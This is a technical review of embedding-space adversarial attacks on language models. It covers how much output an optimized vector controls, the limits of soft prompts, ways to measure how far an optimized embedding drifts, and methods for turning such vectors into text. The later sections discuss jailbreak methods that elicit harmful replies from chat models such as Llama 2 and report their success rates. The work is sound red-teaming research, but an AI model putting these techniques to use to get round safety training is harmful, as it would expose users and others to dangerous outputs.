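For the vector attack, Fort drew a random sequence of tokens as the context and another as the target, then added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first *a* context tokens. An optimizer adjusted the perturbation for 300 steps, with no limit on its size, to make the model continue the context with exactly the target. In one illustration, Fort changed 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first token's embedding, one of them by 8.2, and the model completed "1 + 2 =" with "turtle".

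Fort repeated this for targets of between one and more than a thousand tokens and recorded the length t_max at which success fell to 50%. This length grew roughly in proportion to the number of attacked positions:

t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one free vector controls. In Pythia-70M, t_max was 24.6 tokens with one attacked position, 53.4 with two, 103.2 with four and 345.6 with sixteen. The fitted κ was 24.2.

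To test whether the attack's success depended on how much freedom it had, Fort let it change only a fraction f of each vector's numbers, or required one perturbation to work for n different context–target pairs at once. On Pythia-1.4B the results followed t_max = κ·f·a/n, so halving the fraction of adjustable numbers reduced t_max about as much as doubling the number of pairs. On Pythia-70M, placing up to about 100 random tokens between the attacked position and the target had no visible effect, and with 2,000 tokens between them, one vector still controlled about eight target tokens.

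To compare models, Fort divided the bits in a vector by the bits of output it controls: χ = d·p / (κ · log₂ V), with p = 16 bits per number. A lower χ means the attacker needs fewer input bits to control each bit of output.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per free vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
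| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort's abstract describes χ as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25. That fits the Pythia models, but Phi-1's χ is twice the upper figure. The claim that κ grows in proportion to d is also based on models whose d varies only fivefold, and the largest model does not follow the trend.

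Fort ran the token attack only on Pythia-70M, using a random 40-token context and a target of one, two or four tokens. At the first position, the search tried all 50,304 entries in the table, kept the token that made the target most likely, and moved on to the next position. To reach 50% success, it had to replace 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two and 33.4 for four. Fort summarises this as a κ of 0.12, or about eight chosen input tokens for each output token. This average gives more weight to the longer targets, and the usual weighting by precision would give about eleven input tokens per output token.

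One free vector therefore controls about 200 times as much output as one chosen token. If each bit of input gave the attacker the same amount of control in both attacks, a token would be 15.6 / 8,192 ≈ 0.002 times as strong as a vector. The measured ratio was 0.12 / 24.2 ≈ 0.005, so counting bits alone predicts the ratio to within a factor of 2.6, even though the two attacks are very different. This suggests that free vectors are strong mostly because they give the attacker so many numbers to adjust, and that no special property of the region outside the table is needed to explain the gap.

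The remaining factor of 2.6 favours tokens, since a token attack needs 8.3 input bits per output bit and a vector attack needs 21.7. Fort's explanation is that the model learned from tokens, so it responds to them more efficiently than to vectors unlike anything in its training. The search for token attacks tried one position at a time, and a better search might find shorter attacks, which would make tokens look even more efficient. But Fort doubts that the model uses all 16 bits in each number. If it effectively used about six, both kinds of attack would need the same number of input bits per output bit, and tokens would appear more efficient only because the calculation counts unused bits.

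Kuratov and colleagues' results support the linear law but not a fixed capacity per bit. They packed 7,168 tokens of text into 16 vectors for Llama-3.2-1B, close to 16 times the 512 tokens that fit into one. But when they compared models on random words, a single vector added 144 correctly predicted tokens in Pythia-1.4B (7% of the theoretical limit) and 295 in Llama-3.2-1B (15%), though both models use 2,048 numbers per vector. Something about the newer model, probably its training, lets an attacker gain about twice as many correctly predicted tokens from the same number of bits.

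Kuratov and colleagues also used a looser standard of success, counting a text as encoded if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text each time. Tarasov and colleagues found that the remaining errors fall mostly on the first two tokens, which derails the output when the model has to continue from its own words. Under one such protocol, Llama-3.2-1B scored 99% with the correct text supplied and 0.2% without it. Adding tokens only after perfect reconstruction solved this problem, and one vector still held an average of 1,438 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. But placing such a vector before an ordinary prompt nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer by generating text, even with the original passage still in the context. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model to a specific output in a brittle way, without encoding content that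 the model can use for anything else.

Fort's experiments use small models without safety training, and their targets are random, which makes them close to the hardest outputs to force. An attacker who wants a chat model to comply with a request can accept many different replies, and the model already gives some of them a fair probability. If a compliant opening has a probability of one in a million, making it nearly certain takes about 20 bits of control. At 8.3 input bits per output bit, that is about eleven tokens. This rate comes from a 70-million-parameter model and may not apply to a large one, but the example shows why a huge deficit in bits does not necessarily protect a model from text attacks.

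### What free vectors can and cannot express

A bit count leaves open whether a transformer can turn the extra freedom into different behaviour at all. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that some transformers can. For any vocabulary size V and length N, they constructed one that outputs any chosen sequence of N tokens from a single free vector, by storing the sequence in the vector's coordinates:

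s = ((Y₁ − 1)/V, …, (Y_N − 1)/V)

Y₁ to Y_N are the token IDs of the desired output. One ordinary token in the same position could select at most V sequences, compared with V^N for the vector.

In their second construction, the user types one token and the model answers with one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V possible rules for which answer follows which input. For ten tokens, that is ten billion rules. One hidden system token can select at most ten of them, while a single free vector can select any of them.

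Both proofs use weights designed for the purpose, so the model does little more than look up entries in the vector. To test a real model, Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. When they optimized the first input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, though they didn't search exhaustively.

Their negative result concerns attention. A position's attention weight on content position j is the exponential of a score, divided by the sum of those exponentials over all positions. Putting a free vector in front of the content adds a term to the sum but leaves the content's scores alone, so within that layer

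A′_ij = A_ij · (1 − A′_i0)

where A′_i0 is the share of attention that the free vector takes. If a position gave 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three words and the new vector takes half, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%. Their proportions stay the same. The layer's output at that position becomes

t′_i = A′_i0 · W_V s + (1 − A′_i0) · t_i

with t_i the original output and W_V a fixed matrix. The free vector can pull the output towards one fixed direction, W_V s, and the content affects only how hard it pulls. All of this applies equally to ordinary tokens, which are a special case of s.

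Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. When they retrained all the weights to sort in descending order, accuracy was 85%. When they used prefix-tuning instead, it was 0%, even though prefix-tuning is more powerful than a soft prompt because it inserts free vectors at every layer. They trained another small model on four tasks without indicating in the input which one to perform, so it was right about a quarter of the time on each. A prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90–98%.

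A prefix can do more in a deeper model, because a shift in one layer's output can change the attention in the next. With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could combine two of them, sorting digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It could not learn to count how often each digit occurs (1% accuracy). In a four-layer model, a small change to the weights reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters reached 0%, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters.

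*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that soft prompts can't make a single-layer transformer with fixed weights memorise certain datasets. In these datasets, two examples share a token, and the prompt can't set the token's two outputs independently.

Petrov and colleagues infer that successful adversarial prompts draw on abilities the model already has, which safety training has masked but not removed. If so, embedding attacks and text attacks both bring out the same hidden behaviour, and text has a better chance of matching the vectors than one would expect from the bit counts. But although the first version of the paper, from October 2023, concluded that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks" that need new attention patterns, a later version softened this to "may not be able to". The analysis also does not necessarily cover soft prompts placed after the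 content, which is where Schwinn and colleagues put their free vectors. Vectors in that position can draw on the request as they pass through the layers.

### Soft prefixes on untrained networks

Some effects of free vectors may have nothing to do with hidden abilities. In its coin-flip experiments, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* compares free vectors with every possible text prefix of length six. There are only 64, because the only tokens are heads and tails. The authors trained small networks on coins of random bias and looked for a prefix that would make them predict a coin with a bias of 0.2. Six free vectors brought both a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, to the best achievable predictions, but none of the 64 text prefixes did so for either network.

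Six flips fall short because they leave even an ideal predictor uncertain about the coin's bias. After h heads in n flips of a coin of unknown bias, such a predictor estimates the chance of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2). One head in six flips gives 0.25, and the estimate keeps shifting as new flips arrive. Free vectors can make the network much more certain. For a single coin of a kind that occurred in training, the authors show that a long enough sequence of real flips would bring an ideal predictor to the same point, so the advantage of the vectors here is that fewer of them are needed.

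They then repeated the experiment on networks with random weights. A soft prefix made an untrained transformer predict coins of random bias, and even a mixture of two coins, nearly as well as possible. Text prefixes were not effective. The soft prefix's performance dropped quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used for tuning, and soft prefixes did very little for an untrained LSTM.

An untrained network has no skills for a prefix to bring out. One plausible explanation is that random attention weights roughly average over the preceding flips, which gives the proportion of heads, and that is most of what this task requires. Petrov and colleagues' limit would then still hold, since the prefix uses an attention pattern that the random network already has. The result shows that free vectors can make a transformer do a task without relying on anything it has learned about its tokens, and where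 an attack works that way, there is less reason to expect a text with the same effect. But coin flips are a very simple task, so the result doesn't show that free vectors could produce harmful instructions from a network that never learned them.

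## Measuring how far an optimized embedding has moved

Bit counts and volumes describe the whole embedding space, so assessing a particular attack requires measuring the vectors it produced. Drift, the distance between an optimized embedding and the token embeddings, is easy to compute but also to misread. Looking up the nearest token is the most natural check, but it is the least informative.

### Five numbers for each vector

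The first step is to save a copy of every free vector before optimization starts. This starting vector is x₀, the optimized vector is x, the token embeddings are e_i, and their centroid is μ.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | ‖x‖ / ‖x₀‖ | Direction. A vector can turn completely around and keep a ratio of 1. |
| Raw cosine with the start | x · x₀ / (‖x‖ ‖x₀‖) | Length, and much of the movement if all embeddings share a large offset. |
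| Centred cosine with the start | the same, with x − μ and x₀ − μ | Length. It is also unstable if the start lies close to the centroid. |
| Nearest-token distance | the smallest ‖x − e_i‖ over all i | The scale of the table, and where the vector came from. |
| Relative distance | nearest-token distance divided by the typical spacing of tokens | Uneven spacing, since some tokens have near-duplicates and others have none. |

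The norm ratio ρ and the raw cosine c together give the distance travelled:

‖x − x₀‖ = ‖x₀‖ · √(1 + ρ² − 2ρc)

If optimization makes a GPT-J token embedding of length 1.99 10% longer and leaves it with a cosine of 0.9 to its start, the embedding has moved 0.95 units. That is two thirds of the average distance between two GPT-J tokens. The move is large despite the high cosine because even unrelated tokens in GPT-J's embedding table have a cosine of about 0.75.

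"Typical spacing" can mean at least two things. The average distance between two random GPT-J tokens is 1.42, while the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is at most about 1.0, because of the barely trained tokens near the centroid. Either works as a divisor if the report of the attack states which one it used. The smallest distance in the table is not a suitable divisor, because in some models it is close to zero. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plotted the distances between vocabulary items in several models and found that they spread down to zero in Llama but bunch together in Pythia.

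Two mistakes can distort all five measures. The first is comparing vectors at different scales. Some models, including Gemma, multiply each embedding by √d before the first layer, so in Gemma 2 9B a vector taken after this step is on a scale about 60 times larger than the rows of the embedding table. The second is reporting only an average over positions. An attack with twenty free vectors has twenty values of each measure, and the average can obscure one vector that moved very far and produced most of the attack's effect, so the spread is worth reporting too.

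### Baselines

A distance of 0.95 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the distances of other vectors. The obvious comparison is with real tokens, which can be tested by removing one from the table and measuring its distance from the rest. Under-trained tokens should be tested separately because their positions are unusual. Averages of several tokens, and random vectors of the same length as the optimized ones, show what distances to expect from vectors that match no text. The most useful control is probably the starting embedding moved by the same distance as in the attack but in a random direction. If the attack's vectors score the same as this control, the measurement reflects how far they moved but doesn't distinguish the attack's direction from a random one.

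Modeling GPT-J's embedding table as a centroid plus orthogonal residuals gives approximate values. The residuals are not exactly orthogonal, so an unrelated vector has a small positive cosine with its best match among the 50,257 tokens.

| Vector | Norm | Distance to nearest token | Raw cosine with it | Centred cosine with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token left out of the table | 1.99 | 1.37 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
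| Average of two tokens | 1.86 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Average of ten tokens | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Random vector as long as a token | 1.99 | 2.77 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Token moved 10 units in a random direction | 10.20 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

By every measure, the averages lie closer to the embedding table than a real token does, even though no text produces an average as an input row. A small nearest-token distance therefore doesn't show that a vector is word-like. The random vector of equal length is a weak baseline because it scores badly mainly for lacking the offset that all GPT-J tokens share. An optimized vector can beat it just by starting at a token and keeping that offset.

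In the real embedding table, many words have variants much closer than 1.37, which lowers the figure for left-out tokens. The nearest token to an average of ten tokens would probably be one of the barely trained strings around the centroid, about 0.3 away.

### How far the optimizer can go

Because Schwinn and colleagues used signed gradient steps of a fixed size α, a strict limit on movement is easy to derive. After T steps no coordinate can be more than αT from where it began. Summing the squares of d such changes and taking the root gives

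‖x − x₀‖ ≤ √(d · (αT)²) = αT√d

In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, such as Llama 2 7B, the 200 steps of 0.001 used against safety training can move an embedding at most 12.8 units. The limit is 6.4 units for the 100 steps used to try to recover facts that a model had been trained to forget.

A vector reaches the limit of 12.8 units only if each coordinate of the gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the signs were random and independent, 200 steps would move the vector about α√(Td) = 0.9 units. Real runs should fall between these two values, and the ratio of the distance moved to the limit indicates how consistent the gradient's direction was.

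The measured distance also depends on which step the vector comes from. Attacks on single requests triggered the compliant opening after nine steps on average, and no vector can have moved more than 0.58 units by then. Any later movement wasn't needed for the first success. For vectors meant to work on many requests at once, Schwinn and colleagues found that those from the last step were less successful than earlier ones. A distance measured only at the end of a run can therefore describe a vector that is both farther away and less effective than an earlier one. It makes more sense to report the distance at the first success and at the most successful step.

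Other optimizers don't give such a clean limit. Adam usually moves each coordinate by no more than about the learning rate per step, so learning rate × steps × √d is a fair estimate of the maximum distance. In plain gradient descent, the movement also depends on the size of the gradients, so the settings alone don't limit it.

These budgets vary enormously. The attack above could change a coordinate by at most 0.2. Lester and colleagues trained their soft prompts for up to 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.3, which gives a nominal budget of 9,000 per coordinate. The vectors are unlikely to move anywhere near that far in practice, but the settings put no effective limit on where they could end up. So distances measured on soft prompts trained for useful tasks can't simply stand in for distances in attacks.

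How far an optimized vector lies from real tokens also depends on where it starts. Lester and colleagues tried several starting points, including one that draws every coordinate at random between −0.5 and 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions this gives a vector of length about 18, whatever the scale of the embedding table, so with a table like GPT-J's the vector is far from every token before training begins. Schwinn and colleagues found that their results did not depend noticeably on where the vectors started. If many starting points work equally well, an attacker does not need to choose one carefully, but drift is harder to interpret because where a successful vector ends up depends partly on where it began.

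### Why the starting token stays nearest

Researchers often translate an optimized vector back into words by finding its nearest token. In thousands of dimensions, a vector can move far from the token it started at and still be closer to that token than to any other.

Suppose a vector starts at token x₀ and travels t units in a random direction u, a vector of length 1. Its squared distance from x₀ is t². Its squared distance from another token e_j, which lies D away from x₀, is t² + D² − 2t · u·(e_j − x₀). The other token becomes the nearer one when

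t > D² / (2 u·(e_j − x₀))

In GPT-J, D² is about 2.01 for a typical pair. The product u·(e_j − x₀) measures how far the other token lies along the direction of travel. For a random direction u, a token's residual typically extends only 1.003/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 units along u, and the largest extent among the 50,257 tokens is only about 4.2 times that, or 0.066 units. Dividing 2.01 by twice 0.066 gives 15, so a vector typically has to travel about 15 units before any other token is closer than the one it started from.

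The starting token's residual also points slightly along u or against it, so the nearest token changes earlier in some directions and later in others. Allowing for this, about 98% of vectors moved by 10 units would still be nearest to their original token, even though that distance is five times their original length and their cosine with the token has fallen to about 0.2.

Being the nearest token means little at this point, because the vector is 10.00 units from its starting token and roughly 10.03 to 10.17 units from every other token in the table. Moving in a random direction takes the vector away from all the tokens at almost the same rate, so the starting token remains the nearest.

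A vector that moves straight towards a typical neighbouring token changes its nearest token halfway there, after 0.71 units. So if the nearest token changes, the optimizer has probably moved the vector towards the new one. But an unchanged nearest token doesn't show how far the vector has moved, which could be 0.1 units or 10.

The calculation assumes that all tokens have the same length and are equally far apart, so the nearest token by distance is also the nearest by cosine. Real tables contain near-duplicates. The closest pair in the GPT-J sample was 0.043 apart, and an embedding that started at one of them could become closer to the other after moving a unit or two, though the new nearest token would then usually be a variant of the same word. The calculation also assumes that the embedding moves in a random direction, which isn't true of an optimizer. In a table of the same size without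 GPT-J's large offset, the cosine with the starting token would have to fall to about 0.07 before another token became nearest, compared with about 0.13 in GPT-J.

### Where trained soft prompts end up

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, found this pattern in six models. They used soft prompts to give a model skills that another version of it had gained through reinforcement learning, such as solving competition mathematics. Their standard prompt has 256 vectors, each of which starts as the embedding of a token sampled from the vocabulary. After training, 84% to 100% of the vectors, depending on the model, were still closer to their starting token than to any other. Yet in five of the six models, the median cosine similarity between a vector and its starting token was only 0.25 to 0.34.

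If the movement was at right angles to the starting vector, these cosines mean that the typical vector had travelled 2.8 to 3.9 times its starting length. Random movement of that size would almost always leave the nearest token unchanged, so drift without any particular target would produce the same high percentages. The vectors whose nearest token did change, up to 16% in one of the models, are more informative. Some of them probably moved towards another token, or at least towards a variant of the one they started from.

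The changes to the 256 vectors were concentrated in fewer directions than those in shuffled or Gaussian controls, with effective ranks between 44 and 157. Many of the vectors therefore moved in related ways, which looking up their nearest tokens doesn't show.

In the sixth model, the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, the median cosine was 0.999. The vectors could still have moved a long way, because a cosine of 0.999 allows sideways movement of 4.5% of a vector's length. The larger GPT-OSS model seems to have embeddings with norms of around 100. If the smaller model's norms are similar, its vectors could have moved 4.5 units, more than twice the length of a GPT-J token embedding. Zhang and colleagues give no norms for these prompts, so this is a guess. The prompt closed 87% of the gap between the untrained model's predictions and those of the model it was meant to imitate.

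Lester and colleagues were more optimistic about nearest tokens in 2021. They listed the five nearest tokens by cosine similarity for each vector in their trained prompts and found tight groups of related words. One group was "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another was "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors did not produce such groups, and the researchers took this as a sign that the prompts had learned "word-like" representations.

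Random vectors are the wrong control for any vector that started at a token. A vector that starts at "technology" and moves a moderate distance in an arbitrary direction will still have "technology" as its nearest token, followed by variants of that word. The groups could therefore be left over from the starting point. The starting point could also explain why, as they observed, prompts that started from the names of a task's possible answers often kept those names among their nearest tokens.

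Their other evidence is stronger. When the vectors started from random numbers or from sampled vocabulary, the names of the answers still appeared among the neighbours, often for several vectors at once. A random start favours no word, so training must have moved those vectors towards the answers. For prompts trained on a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of them on nature or science, words like "science" and "engineering" were common neighbours. Lester and colleagues gave examples but no distances, so we can infer something about the direction the vectors moved but very little about how far they were from any word.

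Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language, and warned that reading them as text may be misleading. This is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found, although the two conclusions sound opposed. The vectors that Zhang and colleagues measured had recognizable nearest tokens but, in five models, were far from them. Bailey and colleagues add that prompts nobody can interpret could be used to manipulate a deployed model.

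Whether a prompt ends up among the token embeddings or outside them also depends on how it is trained. In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024) trained 20 vectors on Llama 3.2 1B for question answering and arithmetic, using several starting distributions. They drew some starting vectors from a round Gaussian centered at the origin and others from a Gaussian fitted to the model's own embeddings, and one method avoided the densest part of the embedding table. The trained vectors clearly separated from the token embeddings under some combinations of starting distribution and learning rate, and stayed among them under others. Answer quality was about the same in every case, although vectors that started far from the token embeddings took longer to reach it.

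This is good evidence that a soft prompt's distance from real tokens doesn't measure how well it works, and that a prompt can succeed without drifting far. The evidence about distance is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots. Sedov and colleagues projected the 2,048-dimensional embeddings onto two principal components. Projecting a displacement in a random direction onto two dimensions shrinks it to about 3% of its true length, so a vector 10 units from every token could appear 0.3 units away. A clear gap in the plots therefore means the vectors are apart, but vectors whose points overlap may or may not be close.

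A few smaller observations fit the same picture:

- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained the input vector of an invented token, starting from the word "thing". In OLMo the cosine with "thing" stayed at 0.77. In Qwen and Gemma the vector ended far away, with "thing" still the nearest word in the vocabulary. The authors compared these cosines with the median token's cosine to its own nearest neighbour, which is the left-out-token baseline described above.
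- *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, an undated online essay, lists the nearest tokens to a prompt trained to make answers concise. They include "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine of about 0.09. In a space of 2,000 to 4,000 dimensions, the best match for a purely random vector would have a cosine of 0.07 to 0.10. If the essay's model is of that size, these words are what chance would supply.
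- *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) showed that the nearest tokens can even be chosen in advance. For each of five classification tasks, its authors found prompts that did the task well while their nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text, such as the definition of a different task.

These vectors all came from training runs rather than attacks. The runs were long or had large learning rates, and their tasks needed more than a compliant first sentence.

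### Distances in attacks

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) proposes a defence against jailbreaks and tests it with an embedding attack on Gemma and Llama models. The attack adjusts the embeddings of the harmful request itself, without adding any vectors, for 500 steps to make the model likely to produce the first 16 tokens of a harmful reply. The authors considered limiting how far the attacker could move the embeddings, so they compared the embeddings from successful, unrestricted attacks with their starting values. The norms and cosines relative to the start were both "very close to 1". Because the embeddings had moved too little for a geometric limit to be useful, the authors instead limited how many coordinates the attacker could change and set a minimum size for each change. Without the minimum size, the attack almost always succeeded against every defence they tested.

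A cosine similarity "very close to 1" could describe different distances. If the norm is unchanged, a cosine of 0.99 means the embedding has moved by 14% of its length, and 0.999 means 4.5%. For a GPT-J token embedding, this would be 0.28 or 0.09 units. Both distances are well below the typical spacing between tokens, and far less than the task prompts moved in five of Zhang and colleagues' six models. It seems plausible that an attack needs less movement because it only has to shift the model towards a kind of reply it can already produce.

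Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, also optimized the request's own embeddings, on four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, two AI judges agreed that 72% to 79% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced each optimized vector with its nearest token by cosine similarity, they recovered the exact original request every time. They conclude that the perturbations are small.

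As the GPT-J calculation shows, recovering the original text is weak evidence for that, and the attack's settings are better evidence. The attack takes 100 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, so a coordinate can move by roughly 0.03 and a 4,096-number vector by roughly 1.9 units. Hard requests get up to four attempts, but each starts again from the original embeddings, so the movement doesn't accumulate. In GPT-J's embedding table, 1.9 units would be more than the average distance between two tokens, but a move of that size would almost never change the nearest token. Whether 1.9 units is a large distance in the models that Li and colleagues attacked depends on the scale of those models' embedding tables.

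The attack also penalizes the squared distance from the start, with a weight of 0.0001. This penalty probably has little effect, because even if every vector in a 30-token request moved the full 1.9 units, it would add only about 0.01 to the loss. If the vectors stay close to the start, this is mostly because the optimizer takes few steps, and small ones.

For attacks that append free vectors, the settings Schwinn and colleagues used give an upper limit on how far the vectors can move, but not a measured distance. They say they did not explore how a model's robustness relates to the size of the perturbation needed to break it.

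Measuring only the input embeddings can also miss the vectors responsible for most of an attack's effect. *Steerable by Design* (2026) studied MANCELLE-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that looks up an ordinary input embedding and 14 "value embeddings" for each token. It trained soft tokens to suppress the model's response to steering towards particular concepts. Optimizing all 15 vectors left 28% of the steering effect, optimizing only the value embeddings left 25%, and optimizing only the input embedding left 77%.

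The authors then compared 120 of the fully free soft tokens with the real vocabulary. The input embeddings stayed almost entirely within the range of real tokens, but more than a third of the coordinates of the value embeddings lay outside the range spanned by all real tokens together. Measuring only the input embeddings would have missed this shift.

Checking whether each coordinate falls within the range of real tokens is also a lenient test. If the coordinates of GPT-J's embeddings followed bell curves, a vector at the edge of the range in all 4,096 coordinates would pass, even though it would be about four times as far from the centroid as a typical token. The value embeddings failed this test in a large share of their coordinates, so they are certainly unlike those of any token. The input embeddings passed in nearly all of theirs, so their distance from the nearest token still has to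 be measured.

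## Turning an optimized embedding back into tokens

Drift shows where an optimized vector lies, but not whether any text has the same effect. A more direct test is to convert the vectors into tokens and run the model on the result. The simplest conversion is rounding, which replaces each vector by its nearest token embedding:

Q(x) = the row e_i with the smallest ‖x − e_i‖

The rounded tokens also have to survive the round trip through text.

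### What a pass or a failure proves

If the rounded text has nearly the same effect as the vectors, the optimized input is functionally realizable, at least for the requests tried. Judging how much of the effect survived requires comparing the rounded text with both no prompt and the text the vectors started from. The second comparison matters because rounding often restores the starting text, as it did for every request in Li and colleagues' attack. Running those restored requests would only show how the model responds without the attack.

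A failure proves much less. With GPT-J's vocabulary there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, and rounding tries one of them. The loss it adds has two parts:

L(rounded text) − L(vectors) = [L(rounded text) − L(best text)] + [L(best text) − L(vectors)]

The first bracket is the loss due to the conversion method. The second is the loss due to having to use text at all, which is what realizability is about. Rounding measures only their sum. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks that train as weighted mixtures of logic gates and then keep only the highest-weighted gate at each position. Keeping those gates does not necessarily give the best discrete network, even if the conversion causes no loss.

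### Rounding once and rounding at every step

If the optimized vectors are rounded to their nearest tokens only at the end, the optimizer lowers L(x) for unconstrained vectors, and nothing in the objective favours vectors that still work after rounding.

Rounding after every step keeps the search on real tokens but can stall it. Typical GPT-J tokens are 1.42 units apart, so a vector that moves 0.1 units towards a neighbour rounds straight back to where it was, however often this happens. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoided this by keeping a continuous copy p of the prompt. Each step rounds the copy, computes the gradient at the rounded tokens, and applies it to the copy:

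p′ = Q(p)

p ← p − γ ∇L(p′)

Here γ is the step size. The small movements now add up, and after eight steps of 0.1 the copy has passed the halfway point and rounds to the new token. The final rounding adds no loss because the method evaluates real tokens at every step. Restricting the prompt to real tokens still leaves it with a higher loss than a soft prompt, which can use any embedding.

Wen and colleagues made this comparison by having GPT-2 Large classify film reviews as positive or negative and sort news articles into four topics. The news prompts were three tokens long and trained on very few examples.

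| Accuracy | Film reviews | News, 2 examples per topic | News, 4 examples per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task template alone | 80.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| With optimized text | 88.1% | 70.9% | 74.2% |
| With a soft prompt | 93.4% | 74.9% | 79.9% |
| Share of the soft prompt's gain that text achieved | 58% | 76% | 73% |

Text therefore achieved well over half of the gain. On film reviews, two older methods that round the prompt itself after every step reached 87.6% and 88.3%, so the continuous copy does not explain the result there. Those methods used learning rates of 1 to 10, while the new method used 0.1 to 0.5, which is consistent with the idea that rounding erases small steps.

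The optimized text also worked on other models, raising T5-LM-XL's score from 52.8% to 63.3% and a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model's score from 58.7% to 72.4%. T5 uses a different tokenizer, so the prompt must have worked there as text, not just as a sequence of GPT-2 tokens.

In one experiment, text did better than free vectors. Wen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well text and images match, to optimize prompts to match a picture. They then gave the prompts to an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. On one collection of pictures, the images generated from eight tokens had a similarity of 0.70 to the originals, compared with 0.41 for eight free vectors. Free vectors are guaranteed an advantage only on the objective they are optimized for, and that advantage may not carry over to a different use.

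### Mixtures of tokens

Another approach is to optimize a blend of tokens at each position and gradually force the blend towards one of them:

x = w_1 e_1 + … + w_V e_V, with every w_i ≥ 0 and the weights summing to 1

A weight of 1 on a single token gives exactly that token's embedding, and gradient descent can adjust the weights smoothly. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) projects the result back onto valid weights at the end of each update, which tends to set many of them to zero. A second projection limits how spread out the weights are, measured by the Gini index, 1 − Σ w_i², which is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mix of two.

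In the simple model of GPT-J's embedding table, concentrating the weights reduces how far rounding moves the vector. Rounding an even mix of two tokens to one of them moves it 0.71 units, while rounding a 90–10 mix to the heavier token moves it only 0.14.

Optimizers don't produce such lopsided mixes by themselves. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024) reports that the solutions usually spread weight over many tokens, so converting them to real tokens weakens the attack. Its method therefore allows fewer tokens in each mix as the optimization proceeds. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) adds a penalty for the divergence between each mix and its heaviest token. In the direction that stays finite, this divergence is the negative natural log of the largest weight, which is 0.69 for an even mix of two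 tokens, 0.11 for a 90–10 mix and 0 for a single token.

Mixtures also have uses outside attacks. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses them to recover a model's input from its output. It starts with equal weight on all tokens, which puts every position at the centroid. The original input has exactly the right effect, so if the method fails, the search has missed a text that exists.

### Penalizing distance

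Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, kept the free vectors and changed the objective. To the usual loss they added a penalty on each vector's squared distance from the centroid μ:

L(x) + (λ/2) Σ ‖x_i − μ‖²

They rounded the optimized embeddings to tokens once, at the end of optimization. The table compares their method with the unpenalized attack of Schwinn and colleagues and with the projected mixtures described above. Each figure is the share of 200 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, under the stricter of two scoring thresholds.

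| Chat model | Free vectors, no penalty | Mixtures of tokens | Free vectors, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 7% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14% | 18.5% | 48% |
| Falcon 7B | 13% | 19% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5% | 38.5% | 60.5% |
| MPT 7B | 17% | 22.5% | 42% |

The figures for the unpenalized attack presumably refer to rounded text, because vectors fed in directly do far better. In experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, such vectors triggered the compliant opening on every test request to Llama 2 7B. Triggering an opening is easier than getting a reply that an evaluator scores as harmful, so the drop from 100% to 5% overstates the damage from rounding, but the damage must still be large.

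The comparison also shows that a failed conversion is weak evidence that no working text exists. On Llama 2 7B, the penalized method succeeded on 31.5% of the requests and the unpenalized one on 5%, so for at least 26.5% of the requests, a working text existed that the unpenalized method did not find.

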